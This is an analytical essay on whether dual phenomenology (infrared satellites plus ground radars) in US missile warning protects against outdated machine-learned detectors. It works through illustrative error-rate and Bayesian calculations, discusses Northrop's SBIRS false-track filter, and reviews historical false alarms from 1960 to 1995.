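# Dual phenomenology as protection against outdated machine-learned missile detectors

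## What is dual phenomenology, and what would a learned detector do in it?

Dual phenomenology is the practice of seeking confirmation of a missile attack from two types of sensor that rely on different physical effects. In the United States these are infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars, which detect radio waves reflected off the missile. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes the practice as a requirement that two different sources confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the United States retaliates. According to *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of nuclear command and control for the Federation of American Scientists, its purpose is to minimize false positives and give decision-makers as much confidence as possible.

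The US military now wants to add software that learns from examples to its missile warning systems. Such software gets worse as missiles and their surroundings change, unless somebody retrains it, and changed software must pass testing and approval (recertification) before it may be used for nuclear attack warning. If the radars would catch the mistakes of an outdated infrared detector, and the satellites would catch those of an outdated radar detector, the update might not be urgent.

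Whether that is right depends a good deal on the kind of mistake. In a false alarm, the system reports an attack when there was only a harmless event or no event at all. In a missed attack, it fails to report a real attack, reports it too late, or reports it as something harmless. Waiting for a second sensor to confirm an alarm guards against false alarms but can make missed attacks more likely.

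### What the two sensors detect

The main US warning satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS. Some of them sit in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, from which a burning rocket motor shows as a hot point against the Earth. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) puts the first detection of a Russian missile about one minute after launch. The motors burn for four to seven minutes, a period called the boost phase, and then the bright source is gone. In *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, Sodders interviewed a Space Force programme manager about hypersonic weapons, who described the same limit, saying that operators get a boost phase "and then it disappears".

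During those few minutes, the satellites provide the launch time, location and heading, and a record of how the plume's brightness changed. Two satellites viewing the plume from different angles can locate it more accurately than one. They are still a single phenomenology because a sunlit cloud or a fire that looks like a plume to one infrared sensor may well look like a plume to the other.

A warning radar detects the missile's body. It sends out radio pulses, times the echoes and builds up a track that computers can use to predict where the body will land. The radars are in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and Britain. Their main limitation is the curve of the Earth. A missile 100 kilometres up is above the horizon only for radars within about 1,100 kilometres of the point beneath it. At 1,000 kilometres up, that distance is about 3,400 kilometres. So a radar in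 Greenland can't detect a missile launched from a silo deep inside Russia until the missile has climbed and travelled a good part of the way.

Blair, a former missile launch officer, described how the people receiving the warning would spend the roughly 30 minutes of an intercontinental missile's flight.

| Minutes after launch | What happens, according to Blair | Data available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the plume | Infrared |
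| 4 | Warning teams report their initial confidence in the threat: none, medium or high | Infrared |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials notify the president and open a conference | Infrared |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options | Infrared |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and warning teams confirm the attack | Infrared and radar |
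| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order to respond | Infrared and radar |
| 27–30 | Warheads begin to detonate | Infrared, radar and detonation sensors |

In this timeline, the first confidence report and the president's first briefing both come before radar data is available. Hays remarks that SBIRS indications alone might be enough to wake the president. Radar confirmation therefore affects the confident assessment of an attack much more than the first alert. By Blair's figures, only two to seven minutes pass between radar detection and the order.

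The two sensors also observe the missile at different times. The infrared signal ends by the seventh minute at the latest, and the radar signal starts in the tenth at the earliest. For at least three minutes, and perhaps as many as eleven, neither sensor detects the missile. A person or program then has to decide whether the object on the radar is the one the satellite lost. The Space Force intends its newer satellites, in lower orbits, to shorten the gap between the two signals.

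### One event, from hot spot to warning

Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment (ITW/AA) is the certified American system that connects the sensors to the national leadership. It includes the sensors, the processing centres and the links between them. The fullest public account of how it operates is SI 534-16, an instruction issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018. Its director, Hayes (not the Hays above), published a close reading of it, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026). He warns that newer orders may have superseded the instruction and that the military may have replaced much of the equipment, but he thinks the main design still holds.

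In the instruction, Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. Suppose a single Russian missile is on its way to North America.

**Detection** means identifying a "mission event", such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, against background noise. The noise includes aurora, solar glare and interference, and crews must also exclude known satellites. Software and operators at the satellite control station in Colorado detect the missile by distinguishing its plume from everything else that is warm or shiny.

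**Discrimination** means separating events that threaten the United States or its interests from events that do not, using characteristics such as location and azimuth (the compass direction of flight). A Russian test shot into the Pacific might pass the detection step but be ruled out as a threat in this one. The missile in the example is not ruled out, because its heading could bring it to North America.

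**Notification** means sending the results to command centres by computer link or voice, including the who, what, when and where needed for a decision.

Several minutes later, the radar crews perform the same three roles with their own data. A team called the Missile and Space Domain correlates the reports and advises the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command for aerospace warning, who assesses whether North America is under attack.

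Strategic Command acknowledges that each role involves a trade-off between doing the job and producing "anomalous" reports. Staff can adjust the trade-off, in practice by setting a threshold, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". A lower threshold lets the system detect fainter missiles, but it also picks up more aurora. For regional missile warning, where flights are short, commanders have chosen speed and accept more false reports. The standard for strategic warning is "unambiguous" information, an ambition that Hayes considers often misleading, "if not delusional". The same satellites and control station serve both kinds of warning.

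The instruction uses dual phenomenology to define **warning coverage**, the system's capability to detect intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles by both phenomena. Staff derive it from two ratings, one for infrared and one for radar. Each rating is green if the system covers at least 75 percent of a defined threat area, yellow if it covers at least 25 percent but less than 75, and red below 25 percent. The ratings measure only how much of the area is covered, so under the published definition a satellite system could cover the whole threat area and rate green while its software failed to recognise a missile that had entered service the year before.

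War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* lists space-based sensors for nuclear detonations as part of attack warning, along with radars and infrared satellites. Most of these detonation sensors are on GPS satellites. They can establish that a weapon has gone off, which is valuable if the earlier reports conflict, but in Blair's scenario they detect nothing from the incoming missiles until about the 27th minute.

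### What a learned detector is, and how it goes stale

A learned detector is software that decides from sensor data whether an event is a threatening missile, using rules fitted to examples. Engineers collect past events, label each one (a missile, say, or a false track) and describe it by features such as speed, altitude and brightness. A training procedure then adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers match the labels in this training data as closely as possible. Given a new event, the finished detector typically produces a score, and any event scoring above a chosen threshold counts as a missile. Such a detector could be used for detection, discrimination or both, on the infrared or radar side.

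The scores are trustworthy where training data are plentiful. The software must also score events unlike any of its training examples, and those scores can indicate high confidence even when they are quite wrong.

A stale detector is a learned detector whose training data no longer match the missiles, launches or backgrounds it observes. A detector can become stale without any software fault. Handwritten rules also go out of date, but an engineer can read a rule such as "ignore anything that burns for less than a minute" and see which new missiles it would exclude. The engineer usually has to test a learned rule to find out what it would exclude, and testing requires data on the new missiles.

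Staleness can show itself in three ways, which are easiest to grasp from invented cases:

- *A false alarm.* The Space Force launches a more sensitive satellite. It picks up faint glints that the old satellites never registered, and the detector, which has no examples of them, scores some of them as missiles.
- *A missed attack.* An adversary fields a missile with a dimmer plume and a shorter burn. In the training data, dim and short-lived tracks were nearly always false, so the detector scores the launch as clutter.
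- *A wrong missile type.* A familiar booster carries a hypersonic glide vehicle, which manoeuvres after the rocket burns out. The detector recognises the booster, labels the event an ordinary ballistic missile, and the predicted impact area is wrong.

Strategic Command already has names for these kinds of errors. In the part of SI 534-16 on regional warning, a "false report" is a released report of an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria. A "mission failure" is a qualifying missile event that an operator did not release, and "event mistyping" is a report that puts an event in the wrong category. These definitions concern people and procedures in the regional system, but they match closely enough to show that staleness would be another cause of errors Strategic Command already recognizes.

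If the detector mistypes an attack as a space launch, it has missed an attack, and if it mistypes a space launch as an attack, it has raised a false alarm. Mistyping is a separate kind of error only when the detector confuses one kind of attack with another. The warning is then right that an attack is under way but wrong about where it will land or how long there is to respond.

### Machine learning in US missile warning: the public record

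Hays reports that SBIRS and the nuclear detonation sensors have gone through certification, a formal process meant to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended even in an extreme crisis. Classified directives govern the process. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, a November article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) describes the existing warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators who interpret the data and assess the threat. Neither Hays nor Agahi identifies a certified learned detector in strategic warning.

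The best-documented candidate is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which Northrop Grumman has developed for SBIRS. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, explains that the Space Force wants it because its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These false alarms are tracks that operators look at and dismiss, not false reports of nuclear attack. The figures imply five or six real events a month, whereas Hayes cites between six and 20 missiles in a single quiet shift. The two sources are presumably counting different things, but the burden on operators is clear from either count.

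The software analyses dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false. Sodders reports that a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks showed that the Space Force could use it to cut false tracks by 80 percent without discarding any real event. At the operational ratio, that would still leave 240 false tracks for each real one.

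The zero matters more, because a filter like this would contribute to a missed attack by discarding a real event. How reassuring it is depends on how many real missiles the study included, which Sodders does not report. If the mixture had matched the operational ratio, the 100,000 tracks would have included about 83 real events, and a filter that loses 3.5 percent of real missiles would have about a one-in-twenty chance of losing none of them. The developers may well have used many more real tracks, but tracks from past operations can only test the filter on missiles that have already flown and that the existing system detected.

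It is also unclear what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that reach operators, which suggests that operators don't see rejected tracks. But John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would flag a doubtful track and still show it to a person, who would decide. If Stengel's description is accurate, an outdated filter would bias operators, but they could overrule it. If the software hides rejected tracks, operators may never know there was anything to overrule. Stengel also said that as countries modify their weapons or bring out new ones, the developers have to add them to the training scenarios.

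The Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use by early 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that it would enter the SBIRS ground stations and start operating that year. There appears to be no public confirmation that this happened. Agahi, writing in late 2026, still refers to it as software that Northrop was developing in 2024. The software can therefore be described only as tested and scheduled for use, with its current status unknown.

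The ground system around it is changing too, as the Space Force replaces the SBIRS processing with a system called FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). According to Space Operations Command, one squadron in Colorado accepted a delivery that included FORGE's data-processing software on 23 September 2025. Sodders says that by early 2027 FORGE should support the squadron that carries out the round-the-clock "no-fail" warning mission, and mentions plans to add ground radar data later. Neither that article nor Space Systems Command's announcement of the acceptance mentions machine learning, so FORGE is evidence of new software in missile warning but not of a learned detector.

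A project of the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, is further off. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September that the office had asked companies for AI tools that would combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence and issue alerts with confidence scores, ideally within two seconds of the data's arrival. The office's original request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, is for prototypes, with responses due on 24 September 2026. It doesn't mention nuclear warning or ITW/AA. But the office says there that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current", which is the staleness problem, and lists automated monitoring and retraining among the features that would set a bid apart.

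Evidence beyond these projects is mostly indirect. The commander of Strategic Command told the Senate in 2025 that the command will use AI to speed up human decisions, with a person "in the loop" for all critical actions. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, conclude that integration is very probably under way, based on such statements and on agreements between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories. They may be right, but a laboratory's evaluation of a language model is weak evidence about the software that distinguishes missile plumes from glare. They also expect AI to reduce false positives in strategic warning, but that is a forecast.

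The public projects concern infrared tracks or the combination of many sources, and no comparable learned detector for the warning radars has been announced. A system with a learned detector on each sensor is therefore, for now, only something the United States might build. It is also not public how often the Space Force would retrain the Northrop software, what evidence that it was outdated would trigger an update, or whether adding such a filter to a certified system would require recertifying it.

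### The argument

Hays, Hayes and Stengel each make part of the case for relying on the second sensor, but none of them argues that it allows slower retraining. The argument below is a reconstruction, in the strongest form that seems fair. The word "error" in the third step needs attention because it covers both false alarms and missed attacks.

1. The United States assesses a missile attack with high confidence only when infrared satellites and ground radars each indicate one.
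2. The two sensors rely on different physical effects, so an event that misleads the detector on one will seldom mislead the detector on the other.
3. Therefore, when a learned detector on one sensor goes stale, the other sensor will usually prevent its errors from becoming errors in the final assessment.
4. The reason to retrain and recertify a learned detector is to keep errors out of the final assessment, and each round costs money and time and may introduce new faults.
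5. Therefore, under dual phenomenology, the United States can safely retrain and recertify its learned detectors less often than it would have to if each worked alone.

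## How much protection does a second sensor give if the two fail independently?

The argument for slower retraining depends on its second step, that an event which misleads one detector will seldom mislead the other. The simplest version of this claim is that the detectors' errors are statistically independent, meaning that, given the kind of event, an error by one does not make an error by the other more likely. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives dual phenomenology as an example of characterising an event by two independent means. Real detectors may not fail independently, but if we assume they do, we can calculate exactly how much protection the second sensor gives.

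### Two rules for combining two reports

Suppose an infrared detector and a radar detector each wrongly flag a harmless launch as an attack with probability f, and miss a real attack with probability m. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) describes two simple rules for combining such detectors, called AND and OR. Under the both-sensors rule (AND), the system declares an attack only if both detectors indicate one. Under the either-sensor rule (OR), a single indication is enough. If the detectors fail independently, the combined error probabilities are as follows.

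| Rule | False alarm | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both-sensors | f₁ × f₂ | 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) |
| Either-sensor | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) | m₁ × m₂ |

Under the both-sensors rule, a harmless launch causes a false alarm only if both detectors classify it as an attack, so the probability of a false alarm is the product of two small probabilities and much smaller than either. But both detectors must also recognise a real attack, which happens with probability (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are their miss probabilities. The combined miss probability is therefore higher than either detector's own, unless one of them never misses. The either-sensor rule makes misses less likely and false alarms more likely.

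Suppose each detector wrongly flags a harmless launch with probability 0.001 when fresh and 0.01 when stale, and misses an attack with probability 0.02 when fresh and 0.3 when stale. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Stale detectors | Both-sensors: false alarms | Both-sensors: missed attacks | Either-sensor: false alarms | Either-sensor: missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4% | 1 in 500 | 0.04% |
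| One | 1 in 100,000 | 31% | 1 in 91 | 0.6% |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 51% | 1 in 50 | 9% |

The false-alarm rates strongly support the argument for slower retraining. Two stale detectors that must agree produce a tenth as many false alarms as one fresh detector working alone. With 1,000 harmless launches to judge each year, two fresh detectors would jointly raise a false alarm about once in 1,000 years, and two stale ones about once in ten years. Once in ten years might still be far too often for nuclear warning, but a single stale detector would raise ten false alarms a year.

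Under the same rule, the second sensor gives no protection against missed attacks. A stale detector working alone misses 30 percent of attacks, and adding a fresh detector raises that to 31 percent. Going stale adds 0.28 to a detector's own miss probability, and 98 percent of that increase carries through to the combined verdict, compared with only 0.1 percent of the increase in its false alarms. This is because a radar detector can block a false infrared alarm but can't correct an infrared miss.

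In a War on the Rocks article, Nuño and Standley of the National Defense University describe the same effect in nuclear detonation detection. If the ground software requires several sensors to agree before it issues a report, it is less likely to report a real explosion. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome", and the military has to field more sensors to make up for it. They blame it partly on suppliers who also do the systems engineering, and so have a reason to specify more of their own equipment.

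In American missile warning, infrared alone can trigger the first alert, so the either-sensor figures are a better guide to that stage. The both-sensors figures still apply to the high-confidence assessment. With one stale detector and one fresh one, the first alert fails only 0.6 percent of the time. But if the infrared detector misses, the alert has to wait for the radars, which takes at least nine minutes by Blair's timeline.

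### How likely is an attack once the detectors report one?

The error rates start from a known event and give the probability of a report. The people who receive a warning have the report and need the probability of an attack. Bayes' rule connects the two, and Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply it to attack warning in its odds form:

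odds of attack after a report = odds before it × (probability of the report if there is an attack ÷ probability of the report if there is none)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the report is as evidence of an attack. In the example it is 0.98 ÷ 0.001 = 980 for a fresh detector and 0.7 ÷ 0.01 = 70 for a stale one. If two sensors fail independently, the ratios for their reports multiply.

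The odds before the report depend on the prior, which is the probability, before the detectors judge a launch, that it is an attack. In a calm period the prior must be tiny. The table below again uses invented values, one in a million for a calm period and one in 1,000 for a severe crisis.

| Detectors reporting an attack | Probability of attack, calm | Probability of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
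| One stale | 0.007% | 7% |
| One fresh | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two stale | 0.5% | 83% |
| One fresh, one stale | 6% | 98.6% |
| Two fresh | 49% | 99.9% |

In calm conditions, a single alarm is almost certainly false, and agreement between two fresh detectors raises the probability of a real attack only to about one half. The case for dual phenomenology is still strongest here, because confirmation turns a nearly worthless report into one that deserves the president's attention. The false-alarm column doesn't show how much harm staleness does in these conditions. Two stale detectors jointly raise a false alarm on only one harmless launch in 10,000, but real attacks are so much rarer than harmless launches that about 199 in 200 of their joint alarms are false.

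In the crisis column, raising the prior a thousandfold does about as much as adding a second fresh detector, so one report in a crisis is about as persuasive as two in a calm period. Whether that is reasonable depends on where the higher prior came from. Agahi points out that an AI system may lack the understanding of political and military context needed to decide whether a launch is a genuine threat. In Bayesian terms, this context belongs in the prior, and agreement between sensors cannot correct the prior if it is wrong.

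A missing report is evidence too. Suppose that in the crisis a fresh infrared detector reports an attack and the radar detector does not. If the radar detector is fresh, the probability of attack falls from 50 percent to 2 percent, and the staff can mostly relax. If it is stale, the probability is still 23 percent. Under the both-sensors rule, the staff withhold the high-confidence assessment in both cases.

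The Chair–Varshney rule would do better by giving less weight to the stale detector's silence. It weights each detector's report by that detector's error rates, then adds up the results. But according to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks*, using the rule requires knowing those error rates, the prior probability of attack, and how serious each kind of mistake would be. For a stale detector, the error rates on file are out of date. An officer who applied the old rates to two stale detectors in calm conditions would put the probability of attack at 49 percent when it was really half a percent. Measuring the current rates would take data on the new missiles and backgrounds, which is much of what retraining requires.

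The figures would be uncertain even for an up-to-date detector. One of the main problems in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* is how much weight analysts should give to uncertainty about such probabilities when the evidence behind them may be thin and an accidental nuclear attack is possible.

### Can more sensitive thresholds recover the missed attacks?

Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that the 31 percent figure comes from an example in which each detector keeps the threshold it would use alone. Requiring confirmation removes so many false alarms that each detector can run at a lower threshold, where it raises more false alarms but catches more real attacks.

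Researchers in other fields have found that this adjustment matters a great deal. *Combining Multiple Biometrics* considers two identity tests, one strong and one weak. In a batch where the strong test alone makes 200 errors, combining the two at their original settings produces 1,100, whether the rule is AND or OR. The combination outperforms the strong test alone only if someone changes the settings. In *Distributed Detection Fusion via Monte Carlo Importance Sampling* (2016), which simulated ten sensors observing one signal through independent noise, AND outperformed OR when the permitted false-alarm probability was small, and OR outperformed AND when it was large. In strategic warning, the permitted probability is surely small.

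How much detection a lower threshold recovers depends on how the detector's scores are distributed. The example therefore assumes that scores for harmless launches follow a bell curve, and that scores for attacks follow another of the same width, centered higher on the scale. The error rates already given then determine where each curve lies relative to the threshold. In a fresh detector, the centers of the two curves are 5.1 standard deviations apart. In a stale one, the harmless scores have drifted up and the attack scores down, reducing the gap to 2.9.

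Two fresh detectors with loosened thresholds can produce fewer false alarms and miss fewer attacks than one. A single fresh detector at its original threshold flags one harmless launch in 1,000 and misses 2 percent of attacks. If two detectors are each set to flag one harmless launch in 100, and an alarm requires both, the pair gives a false alarm on one harmless launch in 10,000 and misses 0.5 percent of attacks.

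The next table shows what happens when one of the two detectors goes stale and the thresholds stay at those settings. In the last column, the stale detector has the same 30 percent miss rate, but the cause is a new missile rather than drifting attack scores. The new missile is used in 29 percent of attacks, and the stale detector scores it just like a harmless launch, while still scoring older missiles as well as before.

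| Harmless launches each detector flags when fresh | False alarms, one detector stale | Missed attacks, if all attack scores drift | Missed attacks, if a new missile looks harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,700 | 10% | 28% |
| 1 in 32 | 1 in 230 | 4% | 25% |

If the scores have only drifted, lowering the thresholds is an effective remedy. Staleness had raised missed attacks from 4 percent to 31 percent, an increase of 27 percentage points. The middle setting reverses 21 of those points and still produces fewer false alarms than one fresh detector alone. The most sensitive setting reverses all 27 but produces more than four times as many false alarms as one fresh detector. The both-sensors rule can therefore provide a very low false-alarm rate or considerable tolerance for staleness, but a planner cannot count on both in full.

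The same settings recover only 4 and 6 points against a missile that the detector can't distinguish from a harmless launch. Lowering a threshold mainly catches attacks that score just below it, and this missile scores in the same range as thousands of harmless events. The miss rate at the original threshold is identical in the two cases, so one couldn't tell from it in which way the detector had become outdated.

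More sensitive thresholds also create work. Each detector in the middle row flags ten times as many harmless launches as before, and people or software must process them until the other sensor's data arrive. This work adds to the burden that false tracks already place on SBIRS operators.

### Which error is worse?

Any choice of rule or threshold implies a judgement about how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed attack. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* describes the Neyman–Pearson method, a common way to avoid putting a number on that judgement. Engineers fix a tolerable false-alarm probability and then reduce misses as far as they can without exceeding it. Their choice of limit still reflects how they weigh the two errors.

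Under a rule given by Standley and colleagues, acting on a warning minimises the expected loss if the odds of attack exceed the loss from acting on a false warning divided by the loss from not acting on a true one. In the invented crisis, the odds after two positive reports are about 960 to 1 if both detectors are fresh, 69 to 1 if one is stale and 5 to 1 if both are. By this rule, a president who thought a mistaken launch 100 times as bad as a missed chance to launch should act on the reports if both detectors were fresh, and hold back if either were stale. In their own analysis of attack warning, Standley and colleagues set the probability of detecting an attack at exactly one, on the ground that most systems come close. That simplifies the mathematics but excludes missed attacks, which a stale detector makes more likely.

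A mistaken launch is arguably far worse than a missed warning. Warning cannot stop incoming warheads, but it gives the president the option to launch before they land. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the US military remains ready to do so promptly if the president authorises it. A missed warning would remove that option but leave the submarines at sea able to retaliate. McDonnell (2018), in *Prove It*, a reply to Nuño and Standley, argues that the submarine force alone could obliterate any adversary, and doubts that any hostile leader would gamble on a surprise attack against it. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) adds that in simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hundreds of American missiles in silos would probably survive a first strike as well. A false alarm that led to a launch, by contrast,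 would start a nuclear war that nobody had intended.

On this view, the both-sensors rule is sensible because the reduction in false alarms justifies a higher rate of missed attacks. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe two launch postures that correspond closely to the two rules. Launch on warning accepts evidence from either satellites or radars, while launch under attack requires both. Launch under attack is better at excluding false alarms but leaves less time to decide, because collecting the evidence uses up part of the missile's flight. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Cold War thesis by Navy lieutenant Marsh, found accidental war not very probable under launch under attack and significantly more likely under launch on warning.

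The opposing view is that assured warning prevents attacks. Nuño and Standley argue in War on the Rocks that a surprise strike could destroy the land-based missiles, the bombers on the ground and much of the command system, and that an enemy is less likely to attempt one if it is less likely to succeed. They worry about watch officers who look for harmless explanations, and call the emphasis on eliminating false alarms in detonation detection unhealthy. Barrett reports in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* that some Russian analysts reason similarly about their own forces, arguing that the ability to launch on warning would preserve deterrence even if Russia's missiles could not survive a disarming strike.

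Dodge (2025), in *Political Objectives, Nuclear Forces, and the Enduring Value*, defends keeping American land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order. She considers the danger of accidental launch minimal and opposes any step that would delay a launch. She cites as opponents William Perry, a former defence secretary, and James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, who called for scrapping the missiles. But she also says that the silos are designed to withstand an attack and that their missiles would be available for retaliation afterwards. If she is right, a missed warning would do less harm than her case for prompt launch suggests.

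The disagreement is about whether the prior probability of an attack is fixed. The Bayesian calculation treats it as fixed, so the detectors affect only how well the United States recognises an attack. If Nuño and Standley are right, that probability rises when an adversary believes its missiles would go undetected. An outdated detector would then be dangerous even before it had missed anything, provided the adversary knew or guessed that it was outdated. McDonnell answers that the submarines deter a first strike whether or not anyone detects it coming, so the effect must be slight. McDonnell adds that those who fear a surprise attack should produce their evidence and weigh it against the danger of a mistaken launch.

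Nobody seems to have convincingly weighed the risk of a mistaken launch against the risk of failing to respond to a real attack. Barrett and colleagues estimated only the first, as the annual probability that the United States or Russia launches in response to a mistaken indication of attack. Their median was 0.9 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.02 to 7 percent, and they advise readers to rely on the ranges and trends more than on any single value. In *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, Paté‐Cornell and Neu (1985) offered a method for computing the probabilities of an accidental strike and an inability to respond under four launch policies, which at least puts both errors in one model. Their method can't provide the probability that an adversary would attack, or how far that probability depends on the quality of the warning.

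Falcone and colleagues would rather reduce the harm from both errors than choose between them. They support "decide under attack", a proposal by the retired admiral James Winnefeld. After a warning, the president could order a delayed response. The forces would carry it out even if he were killed or cut off, but he could cancel it if the warning proved false. This would leave more time for a second sensor to confirm or contradict the first. It would not help with an attack that both sensors missed, because the president would have no warning to act on.

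## How has the second sensor performed in past false alarms?

The error rates in the example above are invented because the real ones are secret. The nearest public substitute is a count of the conferences that American warning staff held about suspicious signals from 1977 to 1983. Marsh obtained this count from NORAD, which has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, according to Barrett and colleagues.

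### How a signal reached the president

In those years four command posts shared the warning data. They were at NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command (SAC, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles) in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a reserve site in Maryland. A signal that looked like a possible attack could lead to up to three conferences.

In a **missile display conference**, the duty officers compared their data and telephoned the sensor sites to check it. If NORAD's commander still thought a threat was possible, he called a **threat assessment conference**, which brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They could order precautions to help the forces survive an attack. The last step was a **missile attack conference** with the president, which nobody had called as of 1985.

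| Year | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Only six of the 999 possible threats went beyond the first conference, but the number of display conferences rose sixfold in six years. Marsh attributes the increase to operators calibrating more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs changing the criteria for calling a conference. A more sensitive sensor can also make a machine-learned detector outdated.

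Marsh writes that the commander could call a threat assessment conference once the site that had supplied the data confirmed it, though his confidence at that point was low. If radar then detected the same launch as the satellites, he reported high confidence, which justified bringing in the president. Marsh places the second detection between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch. Barrett and colleagues describe a stricter procedure, in which radar normally had to corroborate the satellites before the threat assessment conference, and high confidence required more than one radar.

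The known cases fit Marsh's version better. A Senate report, Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, lists the causes of the four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980, and confirmation by a second type of sensor is not among them. Two began with faults in NORAD's data processing. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. In March 1980, a Soviet crew fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands in training, and the projected path of one seemed to reach the United States. (Marsh writes that the sites had no indication of a launch in any of these cases, which can't be right for the last two.)

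In the Kuril case, agreement between two sensors would have confirmed a launch, but not that it threatened anyone. The missiles were real, so an infrared satellite and a radar could both have detected them correctly. To assess the threat, the staff needed a second, independent estimate of where the missiles were going.

### Five false alarms

The best-known alarms include three in the American system and two in the Soviet or Russian one.

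| Alarm | What went wrong | What the other type of sensor detected | What ended the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland, October 1960 | A radar picked up echoes from the moon | Nothing, as there were no warning satellites yet | Officers judged the report false; it gave no impact points |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Simulated attack data reached the live displays | Neither type detected an attack | Staff checked the sensor data |
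| NORAD, June 1980 | A chip put false missile counts into messages | Neither type detected an attack | Staff checked the sensor data |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Satellites registered sunlight as missile launches | Radars detected nothing, but it was too early for them to do so | The duty officer judged the report false |
| Russia, January 1995 | Radar crews took a research rocket for a possible attack | No public account of a satellite report that settled the matter | The rocket flew away from Russia |

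**Errors in one sensor.** A second sensor should help most in cases like those of 1960 and 1983, but it ended neither alarm. The radar at Thule, in Greenland, was new in 1960, and *Time* magazine's *Reaching for the Moon* joked that it had worked "too well". Accounts of the danger differ. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says the signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty, whereas the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes a report that staff quickly understood to be false. The powerful new radar had detected something that its software could not properly interpret, and a new satellite might confuse an old learned detector in a similar way.

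In 1983, Soviet satellites reported five missiles coming from the United States. The usual explanation is sunlight reflected from high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that a real first strike would consist of only five missiles and reported a false alarm. Soviet radars could not have helped him decide, because the curve of the Earth would still have hidden any missiles launched from American silos. Some minutes later, when missiles would have been in view, the radars detected none, which confirmed that he was right.

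**Faults in shared processing.** On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test of NORAD's new computers, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. The false alarm is often blamed on someone who loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander wrote to the Air Force chief of staff (Hartinger, 1980) that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

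The same false attack appeared on displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. All the displays were repeating one error, so an officer who called another post would have heard what seemed like confirmation. Ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. The alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015).

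Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that during one false alarm Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from calling the president when an aide rang to say that other warning systems had reported no launches. The National Security Archive dates this call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

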